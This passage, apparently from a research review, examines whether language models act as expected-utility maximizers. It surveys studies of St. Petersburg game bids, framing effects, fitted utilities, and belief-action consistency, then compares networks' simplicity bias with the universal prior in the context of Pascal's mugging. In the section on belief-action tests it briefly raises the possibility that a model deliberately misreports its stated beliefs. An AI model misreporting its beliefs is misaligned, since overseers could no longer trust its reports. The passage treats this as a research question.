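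Bernoulli's solution doesn't work for every game of this kind, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Suppose the prize for a first head on toss n is 2^(2ⁿ) dollars, so the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on. The logarithm of the prize doubles with each tail, so the expected utility is infinite again.

### What 28 models bid

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. The researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely words, and 30 times at temperature 0.7, where its choices are more random. They took each model's median bid.

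At temperature 0, 25 models made finite bids, with a median of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 models did, with a median of $10. The remaining two or three models bid infinity. Inability to work out the game's expected value does not explain the low bids, because Huang and colleagues had already excluded models that could not do so, such as Llama 3 70B.

The wording of the prompt might explain some of these bids. It asked for a number in dollars and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples, so both medians were amounts that appeared in the prompt. But the researchers also tried a prompt that gave no example amounts and asked for the expected value first. The medians were again $10 and $20, though at the opposite temperatures. Five models bid infinity, but most still bid finite amounts.

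A low bid has several possible explanations. A model may have learned from its training text that sensible answers to this question are small numbers. It may also value money as Bernoulli proposed, or doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes. The low bids are therefore evidence against unlimited maximization of expected money, but not against expected-utility reasoning in general.

### Stopping the game after 20 tosses

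In one variant, the game ends after 20 tosses, and a player who has thrown only tails wins 2^20 dollars, or $1,048,576. Each of the 20 possible positions of the first head still adds $1 to the expected value. The chance of 20 tails is 1 in 2^20, so that prize adds another $1, for a total of $21.

Huang and colleagues put 25 models at temperature 0 and 26 at temperature 0.7 in their category for bids of exactly $21. The category also includes infinite or impossible bids, so a few of these models may not have bid $21.

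A bid of $21 gives full weight to very unlikely outcomes. Two of the 21 dollars come from outcomes with odds of about one in a million each. An agent that ignored every outcome with odds below one in 10,000 would value the game at $13. Most cautious people would also refuse to pay $21, since the player gets back more than that only after four tails in a row, which happens once in 16 games.

These bids are strange compared with those for the full game. The full game always pays at least as much as the short one, and it pays more after 20 tails. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore bid at least as much for the full game, no matter how quickly the value of an extra dollar declines. Yet at each temperature at least ten models must have bid $20 or less for the full game and $21 or more for the short one, since half of the finite bids were at or below the median.

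No single utility function for money explains that pair of bids if the model trusts both offers. Many models seem to have used two procedures, calculating the expected payoff and bidding it when it was finite, but bidding a modest number when it was infinite. A defender of the expected-utility view could answer that a promise of unlimited money is less believable than a promise of at most a million dollars. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way when he trusts the mugger less as the offer grows. But the prompt asked the models to imagine the game and didn't mention who would pay, and the models gave only a number, so their reasons are unknown.

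### Budgets, roles and reminders

The models made some much bolder bids in a repeated version, where they had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so they could afford at most $100 per game. Fifteen models bid exactly $100 at temperature 0, and 13 did at 0.7. An agent maximizing expected money would also bid $100, although it would have less than a 2% chance of winning its $10,000 back.

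Another test offered a single play to models that had either $100 or $10,000. At both temperatures, Huang and colleagues classified 13 models as bidding their full budget or infinity. Only five raised their bids with their wealth while keeping them within reasonable bounds. The other ten responded weakly or not at all to the change in wealth. A model that pays $10,000 for one game has about a one in 8,000 chance of recovering its money. This is the closest any of these models came to the bargain that Pascal accepts.

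These bids may not reflect a calculation. In the repeated version, 100 was both the number of games and an example answer, and a model could read "the most you are willing to pay" as "the most you can pay". However, asking models for the expected value first made such bids more common. Twenty-two models then bid the full $100 per game in the repeated version, and 18 or 19 bid the full budget or infinity in the single game. Reasoning models often calculate an expected value without being asked, so they might bid more like the models that were asked for it first, but the study did not test that separately.

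The researchers also gave the models jobs with average salaries of about $37,000 (sorting farm produce), $119,000 (nursing) and $235,000 (managing computer systems). Only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7 bid more as the salary rose. This is weak evidence against diminishing value, because Bernoulli's formula predicts that bids for the lowest- and highest-paid of these jobs would differ by less than $3 if wealth is proportional to salary.

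Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of response patterns that Huang and colleagues considered human-like from 13 to 27 out of 112, across the four variants and 28 models at temperature 0. But 73 of the 112 patterns stayed in the same non-human category. The researchers' standard for human-like behaviour came from earlier research, since they did not put the same questions to people.

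Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered bids more reliably than it changed these patterns. In three Qwen models tested before and after this training, bids at temperature 0 fell in 25 of 48 comparisons, and patterns that followed a mathematical limit fell from 17 to 8 out of 42. Human-like patterns rose from 2 to 5 at temperature 0 but fell from 3 to 1 at temperature 0.7. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make models bid less without teaching them one consistent way of valuing the game.

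### Small gambles and the stories around them

Models from 2025 and 2026 follow expected value much more consistently when a gamble is small and simple. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, for sums between £0.20 and £12. When the sure amount was a win or loss, it was within 20% of the gamble's expected value in half of the trials, so many choices were close. The table shows how often each model took the gamble.

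| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

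The top five models in the table nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value and leaned towards the sure amount when the expected values were equal. But when the prompt included Kimi K2.5's earlier answers, the model took the better gambles only 74% of the time and the worse ones 26% of the time.

These choices are weak evidence of how the same models value huge sums. Someone with $1,000 and Bernoulli's utility function would also value gambles of a few pounds at almost exactly their expected value, because the function is nearly linear over such small changes in wealth.

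The story around a gamble can determine which option a model takes when the expected values are equal. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a choice between a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, each worth half a point on average. The models played roles such as a coach, a company director or the leader of a state in a border dispute, and each story had one version about gains and another about preventing losses.

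When the coach's team was level with two minutes left, the models chose the certain half point 89% of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, they chose the riskiest option 86% of the time. In the border dispute, they chose the safe option, negotiating, 68% of the time when the story was about gaining territory and 25% of the time when it was about losing it. In a story about changing careers, the models were instead more cautious when they stood to lose.

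Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the same choices in mathematical symbols without the stories, and the framing effect disappeared. The models called the options equal in 396 of 400 cases, and when forced to pick one, they always took the certain gain. This suggests that the models could recognize the equal expected values but used the story to choose between the options. In the military stories, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time and still responded to the framing.

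Payne sees the results as evidence of human biases that the models acquired through language. That is plausible for the border dispute, where the two versions describe nearly the same payoffs. The sports story is less convincing, since a safe half point is useless to a team 15 points behind but not to a team that is level. Because the expected values were always equal, an expected-value maximizer could have made all of these choices. The experiment shows what decides a model's choice when expected values are tied, but not whether a story can make a model give up a large expected gain.

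### Vast stakes without tiny odds

A model that routinely turns down gambles would refuse the mugger whatever payoff he offered. Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which was more risk-averse than Claude Opus 5.

The models in these studies could not win or lose real money. According to *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), people become more risk-averse when real payoffs are scaled up, but their risk aversion does not change when the payoffs are imaginary. It is not known whether language models treat such tasks as imaginary or real, so an agent with access to a bank account might bid differently from a model answering a question about an imaginary coin.

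The experiments with the largest stakes used ordinary probabilities. In one test question from Dhoot and colleagues, a model with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything, while the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second has an average gain almost 50 times as large, but the cautious agent that the researchers wanted to produce takes the first. Other questions in the set involve astronomical sums.

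On the two Gemma models, training that instilled caution about money carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about the number of lives saved. A model could therefore be cautious about money and still gamble when a mugger offers to save many lives.

No published experiment appears to have offered a current language model a single bet with odds of one in a million or less and a payoff large enough to compensate. The game of 20 tosses comes closest, but it mixes its rarest prizes with ordinary ones, and a model can calculate its $21 expected value with a formula it has seen in textbooks. A direct test could keep a gamble's expected value at ten times the sure amount while lowering the odds from one in a hundred to one in 10^20. A model that ignores tiny probabilities would switch to the sure amount at some point. A second version would have to leave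 out the odds and have a stranger promise the payoff, as in Pascal's mugging.

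## Whether one set of beliefs and utilities explains a language model's choices

Many models bid more for a coin-toss game limited to 20 tosses than for the same game with no limit, and no single utility function for money explains both bids. But that question is unusual, and the same models could have consistent preferences about most other things. Researchers have therefore asked language models thousands of other questions and checked whether one set of utilities and probabilities fits the answers. If it does, the model acts as if it maximizes expected utility, at least for questions of that kind.

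### Fitting a utility to every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times and in both orders. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which to ask about, favouring outcomes that looked close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

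From the answers, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome. Models do not always answer the same question the same way, so the fit treats an outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, the fraction is about 1.41, and the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The fit works backwards from such percentages to the means and variances that come closest to producing all of them.

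These utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. The largest models' preferences also formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of triples, whereas random preferences would do so in a quarter of them.

### The utility of a lottery

A utility fitted to guaranteed outcomes does not show how a model treats risk, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximizer would give this lottery a utility of 0.5, so a fitted value of 0.4 would be an error of 0.1. The average error was smaller for more capable models.

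The same happened when the prompt gave no odds. In more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. The correlation between the size of the error and a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68. Mazeika and colleagues think this suggests that models do more than plug stated odds into a formula. But if the Democratic candidates all have similar utilities, any weights produce nearly the same average, so a small error in this example is weak evidence that the model used probabilities.

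The researchers also tested whether models value a situation for what it leads to. In 20 scenarios, two starting situations led to the same two endings with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations more closely matched the probability-weighted value of the endings. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for example by making a promotion less likely after hard work. This suggests the models value hard work according to what it usually leads to.

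The method has trouble measuring very large differences in utility, because a model will pick the better outcome every time whether the difference is ten times the noise in its choices or 10^30 times. Intermediate outcomes can extend the scale, but each adds only a modest amount. Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities lay roughly between −3 and 3, so a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact differ by at most about six units. If a kayak is 0.1 units better than ten dollars, an agent that maximized these utilities would accept at least a 1.6% risk of global devastation to get the kayak instead of the money. It is far more likely that the fitted numbers do not extend to small risks of disaster than that the models are this reckless.

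For quantities of a single good, such as lives saved, the researchers found that a logarithmic curve often fits well:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Here a and b are constants for each good. Multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds 2.3a, so 10^30 lives are worth only 69a more than one life. At a credence of 10^-20, that difference is negligible, so an agent with this curve would keep its five dollars. But a logarithm has no upper limit. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of a, the mugger can win by promising a number of lives with more than about 4 × 10^16 digits, and Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 has far more than that. If the curve held that far and the credence stayed the same, a model would therefore refuse a mugger who promised 10^30 lives but pay one who promised 3^^^^3.

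### Whether the preferences survive a change of format

Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For example, they implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model might deny this preference if asked directly, so it is unclear whether the utilities describe the model or only its answers to one kind of question.

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typos, different phrasings of the question, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". They also placed the questions after long stretches of code. The utilities from all these versions correlated strongly with one another.

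Larger changes to the task matter more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in longer ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences motivate them in realistic scenarios. In one experiment, they offered models outcomes with a high fitted utility in return for high-quality work. They conclude that coherent choices between pairs of outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes work as incentives or affect what a model does elsewhere.

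Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence of some transfer, but the utilities did not predict a large share of the answers.

An incentive can also fail because the model doubts that anyone will deliver a kayak to it, or because it is already working as well as it can. The doubt would matter in a mugging too, since the mugger's offer is an incentive that the listener has to believe. Still, Zhou and Ackerman's result limits what we can conclude from the fitted utilities, because a model that prefers saving more lives when it must answer "A" or "B" may not give up anything to save them.

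The two-answer format also hides preferential gaps, the kind of incompleteness that Thornley thinks a capable agent could have. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and support that reading by showing that the utilities predict other choices much better when such answers are treated as a 50–50 split. But a model with a preferential gap would have to answer the same way. Adding a small bonus to one option, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

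### Whether actions follow from stated beliefs

Expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities, and a model can state a probability that has nothing to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests for this that require no knowledge of the model's utilities. Exact maximization would be too strict a standard for a system that answers partly at random, so they considered a broader class of near-maximizers. Such an agent chooses the probability λ(a) of taking each action so as to maximize

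Σ λ(a) × EU(a) − C(λ)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a and C is a penalty that depends on the whole set of probabilities. One common penalty favours spreading choices evenly. With that penalty, an agent that expects utilities of 1 and 0 from two actions takes the better one 73% of the time. Another penalty discourages departures from a default way of behaving, much as developers often do when they fine-tune language models. A near-maximizer of either kind is about as easy to mug as an exact one, because an expected gain of ten billion lives outweighs any penalty of ordinary size.

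The utility in this definition may depend on the action and the true state of the world but not on the evidence the agent has seen. Without that restriction, any behaviour would fit the definition, for the reason Shah gave in his objection to coherence arguments.

If an agent's stated probability is its real belief, its choices should meet two conditions. First, once we know the stated probability, the agent's action should give us no further information about the truth. A doctor who gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but consistently treats the one who has it knows more than the stated figure conveys. Second, as the stated probability of disease rises, choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that any data meeting both conditions match the behaviour of some near-maximizer of expected utility that sincerely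 holds the stated beliefs.

They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis, with 200 patients for each. The models gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because the action always helped predict the true diagnosis beyond what the stated probability did. Adding the action reduced the prediction error only slightly for the stronger models, by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six gave results consistent with choices that stay the same or shift the right way, and one, Llama on infants with fever, failed.

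Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities agreed with one another. For example, if half of all patients exercise, and the risk is 10% for them and 30% for the rest, the overall risk must be 20%. The language models broke such rules by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and no language model was consistently best. A model can therefore act on its stated beliefs fairly reliably even when those beliefs are not coherent.

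The researchers note that passing the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting. It also would not rule out neglect of tiny probabilities. An agent that treats any risk below one in a trillion as zero would pass, because it still acts on its stated belief alone and its choices never shift in the wrong direction.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to different questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 answers, including probabilities, ratings and decisions. They inferred a degree of belief from some of the answers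 and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse for weak models. In the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of this predictive power, so asking such a model for a probability is a reasonable way to measure its belief.

Many of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer. For example, the prompt could tell the model to act if the probability is at least 10%, offer a bet that wins nine points or loses one, or state that missing a case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. All three imply acting above 10%. When the prompt described the action as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, whose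 actual thresholds also came closest to the instructed ones. This is consistent with Payne's finding that stories change choices between options of equal expected value, because the expected values here almost always differed.

A model's belief about a case can still change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write several separate chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. A reasoning model may therefore not have one fixed credence in the mugger's claim. Its credence could depend on whether its reasoning happens to focus on the possibility that the world is a simulation or on how common fraud is.

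### Accepting and declining contracts

Smolin and Wilder tested only single choices, so no gain or loss carried over to the next one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) put models in the role of a software contractor with a running balance. The models received nine offers in turn, each to write a piece of code that would earn $1 if it worked and lose $1 if it failed. For each offer, they stated their chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers ran 512 sequences, arranged so that the models could complete half of the contracts.

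An agent that cares only about expected dollars accepts whenever its chance of success is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that each model had a roughly consistent threshold of its own at each level of its balance, and that a rule based on these thresholds reproduced nearly all its decisions. The thresholds imply a utility function. At the threshold p, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

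p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the current balance. Suppose the threshold at a balance of zero is 60%, and set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1. Then u(−1) must be −1.5, so losing a dollar hurts one and a half times as much as winning one helps. All the models were risk-averse in this way at every balance.

Barkan and colleagues also point out that the fitted utilities always rise with wealth, as a rational agent's should, but this is not additional evidence of rationality because the equation guarantees it for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. The evidence is how consistently the models followed the thresholds. Consistency was easier to achieve here than in the medical study, because the models wrote the probability and the decision on the same line and could match one to the other. The prompt also told them to decline contracts when they were not confident, which may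 account for some of the risk aversion.

The models nevertheless made poor decisions because they all overestimated their chances of success. Even after feedback on eight contracts, GPT-4.1 at best broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and made a profit, mostly by becoming more cautious rather than by getting better at telling which contracts it could complete. A model can therefore choose consistently and still accept bad deals, including the mugger's if it overestimates the chance that he will keep his word.

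### Training models to act on their beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied six small models with between 5 and 12 billion weights in the Gemma 4 family and nominal sizes of 2 to 9 billion in the Qwen3.5 family. Each question described a case, such as a student who may drop out, and asked for a probability and a choice between acting and holding back. If acting unnecessarily costs c₁ and failing to act when needed costs c₂, the model should act when its probability is at least

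p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose unnecessary tutoring costs 100 and missing a student who drops out costs 1,000. To minimize expected cost, the model should offer tutoring when the probability of dropping out is above a threshold of 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. At 20%, tutoring has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and not tutoring has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the model should offer it. At 5%, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so it should not. The researchers used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 9.1% to 90.9%, and described each pair in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet and a trade. The prompts never stated the threshold.

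When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also changed their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same. Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to 5% to 8% for the three models that did best with it.

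Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on worked examples. For each case, the target answer contained the probability the model had given before it saw any costs and the action that minimized expected cost at that probability. This trained the models to act consistently with their own beliefs about students, whether or not those beliefs were accurate. Training on short answers reduced the contradictions in every model and kept the probabilities much steadier. Training on step-by-step calculations had a larger effect, after which three of the models made inconsistent decisions less than 2% of the time on familiar descriptions.

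The training carried over well to new subjects. After short-answer training, five of the six models had error rates on new subjects within three percentage points of their rates on the subjects used in training. It carried over less well to new descriptions. When the researchers withheld a whole class of descriptions from training, such as both the bet and the trade, the short-answer models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases. Three of the models trained on step-by-step calculations did worse on such descriptions than they had before training.

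The experiment shows that developers can train expected-utility behaviour into a language model with examples and no reward. They can also train in utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. Whether a given model behaves like an expected-utility maximizer may therefore depend as much on the examples its developers chose as on any general pressure towards coherence.

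### From a 9% threshold to odds of 10^-20

The threshold formula also applies to Pascal's mugging. If the payment is worth a thousandth of a life and the mugger threatens 10^30 lives, the threshold is about 10^-33. A credence of 10^-20 in the threat is far above that, so a model that followed the formula would pay.

The lowest threshold was 9.1% in Yamin and colleagues' training and 5% in Smolin and Wilder's tests. As in the experiments with stated odds, a model could ignore every probability below 1% without changing any of its choices in either study, because those probabilities fall below all the thresholds. But such a model would refuse the mugger, while an exact maximizer would pay him. Coherence at these thresholds is therefore almost no evidence about how a model treats odds of 10^-20.

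The way models state probabilities makes the problem worse. Barkan and colleagues asked for percentages, and Smolin and Wilder's fit treated any stated probability below one in 10,000 as exactly one in 10,000. Neither method loses much precision at ordinary odds. In a mugging, a model that writes "0%" will refuse any offer, while one that writes "0.0001%", perhaps only to avoid sounding certain, has valued the threat at 10^24 lives. Which answer a model gives depends partly on habits of phrasing that tests at ordinary odds don't measure.

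There is some reason to think a trained habit could extend to Pascal's mugging. The step-by-step examples end in a calculation that works the same way for numbers of any size, and the caution that Zhang and colleagues taught a model with prizes of up to $100 partly carried over to astronomical sums. But the formula was least reliable on unfamiliar kinds of payoff, and a threat from outside the simulation is unfamiliar. Yamin and colleagues also trained models to withhold a decision when the prompt left out one of the costs, but that would not help here because the mugger states all his terms.

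The training might make a mugging easier. It rewards a model for keeping its probability fixed when only the stakes change. That is right for the student, because the price of tutoring doesn't affect whether he or she will drop out. But the size of a stranger's promise is evidence about whether he will keep it. A model that treated the mugger's promise the same way would keep its probability fixed however many lives he named, as Bostrom's Pascal did.

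## Whether the implicit prior of a trained network resembles the universal prior

A model's response to a mugger who names ever larger numbers depends on how fast its credence falls as the numbers grow. Under the universal prior, credence falls far too slowly to offset that growth. A trained network has no explicit prior, but it has an implicit one, because its architecture and training favour some functions and predictions before the data are taken into account. Researchers have measured this implicit prior and found a strong preference for simplicity, which the universal prior also has. The response to a mugging, however, depends more narrowly on how the network treats extremely improbable hypotheses.

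### Counting the functions that random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network that takes seven binary inputs, passes them through two layers of 40 units and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function resulted each time. The share of draws that produce a function estimates its prior probability.

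If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This gives a probability of about 1.1% for the most common function and one in 89,000 for the thousandth most common. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the curve.

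The researchers then compared each function's frequency with its complexity. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they used a substitute, Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct chunks that a compression program needs to rebuild the list of outputs. All the frequent functions had low complexity, as predicted by a bound from earlier work on random inputs to simple maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

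Here K(f) is the measured complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, a function that is 20 bits more complex has a ceiling on its probability about a million times lower. In a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, probability was also closely related to a different measure of complexity.

These measurements use untrained networks. They also apply to trained networks if training selects each function that fits the data with probability roughly proportional to its prior probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite an earlier comparison in which this was approximately true for several kinds of network trained on images and film reviews.

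Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that neural networks may approximate universal induction because their prior approximates the universal one, though they say that making this rigorous needs more theory. They give only an upper bound on a function's probability. It rules out functions that are both complex and probable, but a simple function may still have a negligible probability. The universal prior also has a lower bound. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) explains that Solomonoff's distribution gives any string at least 2^-ℓ times the probability that a computable source gives it, where ℓ is the length of the source's program. De Blanc's divergence proof needs a lower bound of this kind, and the network measurements don't establish one.

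The measurements also don't extend to probabilities nearly as small as those in a Pascal's mugging. The smallest probability that N draws can measure is 1/N, and a function that appears only once may be far rarer than that, so the researchers left such functions out of most plots. Ten billion draws therefore measure probabilities down to about 10^-10. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude by extending the fitted curve to functions that nobody has drawn. Checking the curve at 10^-20 would take around 10^20 draws.

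### How strong the preference for simplicity is

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 work, varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions to see how much it matters. Their networks had the same seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and each unit passed its total through an S-shaped curve called tanh. In such networks, larger random weights make the outputs more erratic and weaken the bias, so the researchers adjusted it by varying the spread of the weights from 1 to 8.

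The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and were tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other half. On simple targets, networks with a weight spread of 1 generalized much better than those with a spread of 8. On very complex targets, both generalized badly.

The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability shrinks as 2^-K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind at a spread of 1. If each probability shrank as 2^(−0.8K) instead, the total would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions 100 bits more complex would together be a million times more likely. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as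 probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that they were more probable in total.

The researchers saw the same pattern in networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs, where larger weights and more layers led to more errors. The 2^-K scaling does resemble the usual universal prior, which also weights each environment by 2^-K. Mingard and colleagues regard the link to Solomonoff induction, or prediction with a universal prior, as a direction to explore. In the 2023 version they wrote that much more work is needed to tell whether such connections are "superficial or profound". They also think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than the simplicity bias of untrained networks.

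### The preference depends on the architecture

The 2023 version includes a proof that the bias can vanish. In the limit of infinitely many layers and infinitely large weights, a tanh network gives every function the same probability.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied which parts of a network create the bias. They gave random networks two inputs, computed the output at every point of a grid, and treated the result as a grey-scale picture. They counted a smoothly varying picture as simple and one that looked like static as complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the picture, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed.

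Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, almost always produced simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, greater depth and larger weights made the pictures far more complex. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer, tended to make the pictures simpler or kept large weights from making them more complex. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, made the pictures more complex. The number of units per layer made no difference.

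Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced something like white noise. Ordinary methods could train it, but it was practically useless. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, produced simple sequences when their weights were random, but altering their components could change this too.

So a network's bias towards simple functions is partly a result of engineering. Designers kept the components that worked on real data, and these happen to favour simple functions. The universal prior also depends on a choice of reference machine, but switching machines changes each hypothesis's probability by at most a constant factor. Increasing the spread of a network's weights from 1 to 8 changes how steeply probability falls with complexity, so the effect grows with each bit of complexity.

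The implicit priors of trained networks are over functions from inputs to outputs, whereas the universal prior in a mugging is over possible worlds. A simple function need not correspond to a simple hypothesis about the world. "Refuse every stranger who asks for money" and "multiply every number in the message by its probability and act on the total" are both simple policies, so a preference for simple functions gives no clear reason to expect a network to learn one rather than the other.

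### Language models as compressors

Language models predict sequences, so they resemble Solomonoff's predictor more closely than a network that labels 128 inputs does. The usual argument for the resemblance relies on compression. A standard coding method can store a symbol that a model predicted with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a next word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. In pretraining, developers minimize the average of this quantity, called the log loss. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore describes learning to compress well as equivalent to language modelling. It credits *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and others, with showing experimentally that language models are general-purpose compressors.

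The universal prior also gives more weight to shorter descriptions, but it counts the length of the whole program. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* notes that, strictly, the bits needed to store the model's weights should be counted too, because nobody can decode the text without them. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, so by this standard the model provides a short description only of text much larger than that.

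*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison in its title. Claude Shannon's theory of compression uses the statistical regularities of a source, while Solomonoff induction uses any pattern that a program can generate. The digits of π, for example, look random to a statistical compressor, but a short program can print them. Similarly, Valle Pérez and colleagues don't expect neural networks to predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually do so, because the generator is a short program.

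### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks directly towards Solomonoff's predictor, using sequences generated by running random programs on a simple universal machine. Like the meta-trained agents, a network trained on many sources learns to act like a Bayesian mixture of them, and if the sources are random programs, that mixture is Solomonoff's predictor.

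The researchers had to truncate the mixture because there are infinitely many programs, some never halt, and some print forever. They ran only programs of up to L bits, stopped each one after s steps, and kept at most n symbols of output. They prove that as these limits and the amount of data grow, the data's statistics approach those of the universal prior. The network matches those statistics only if it can represent the distribution and training finds it, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic.

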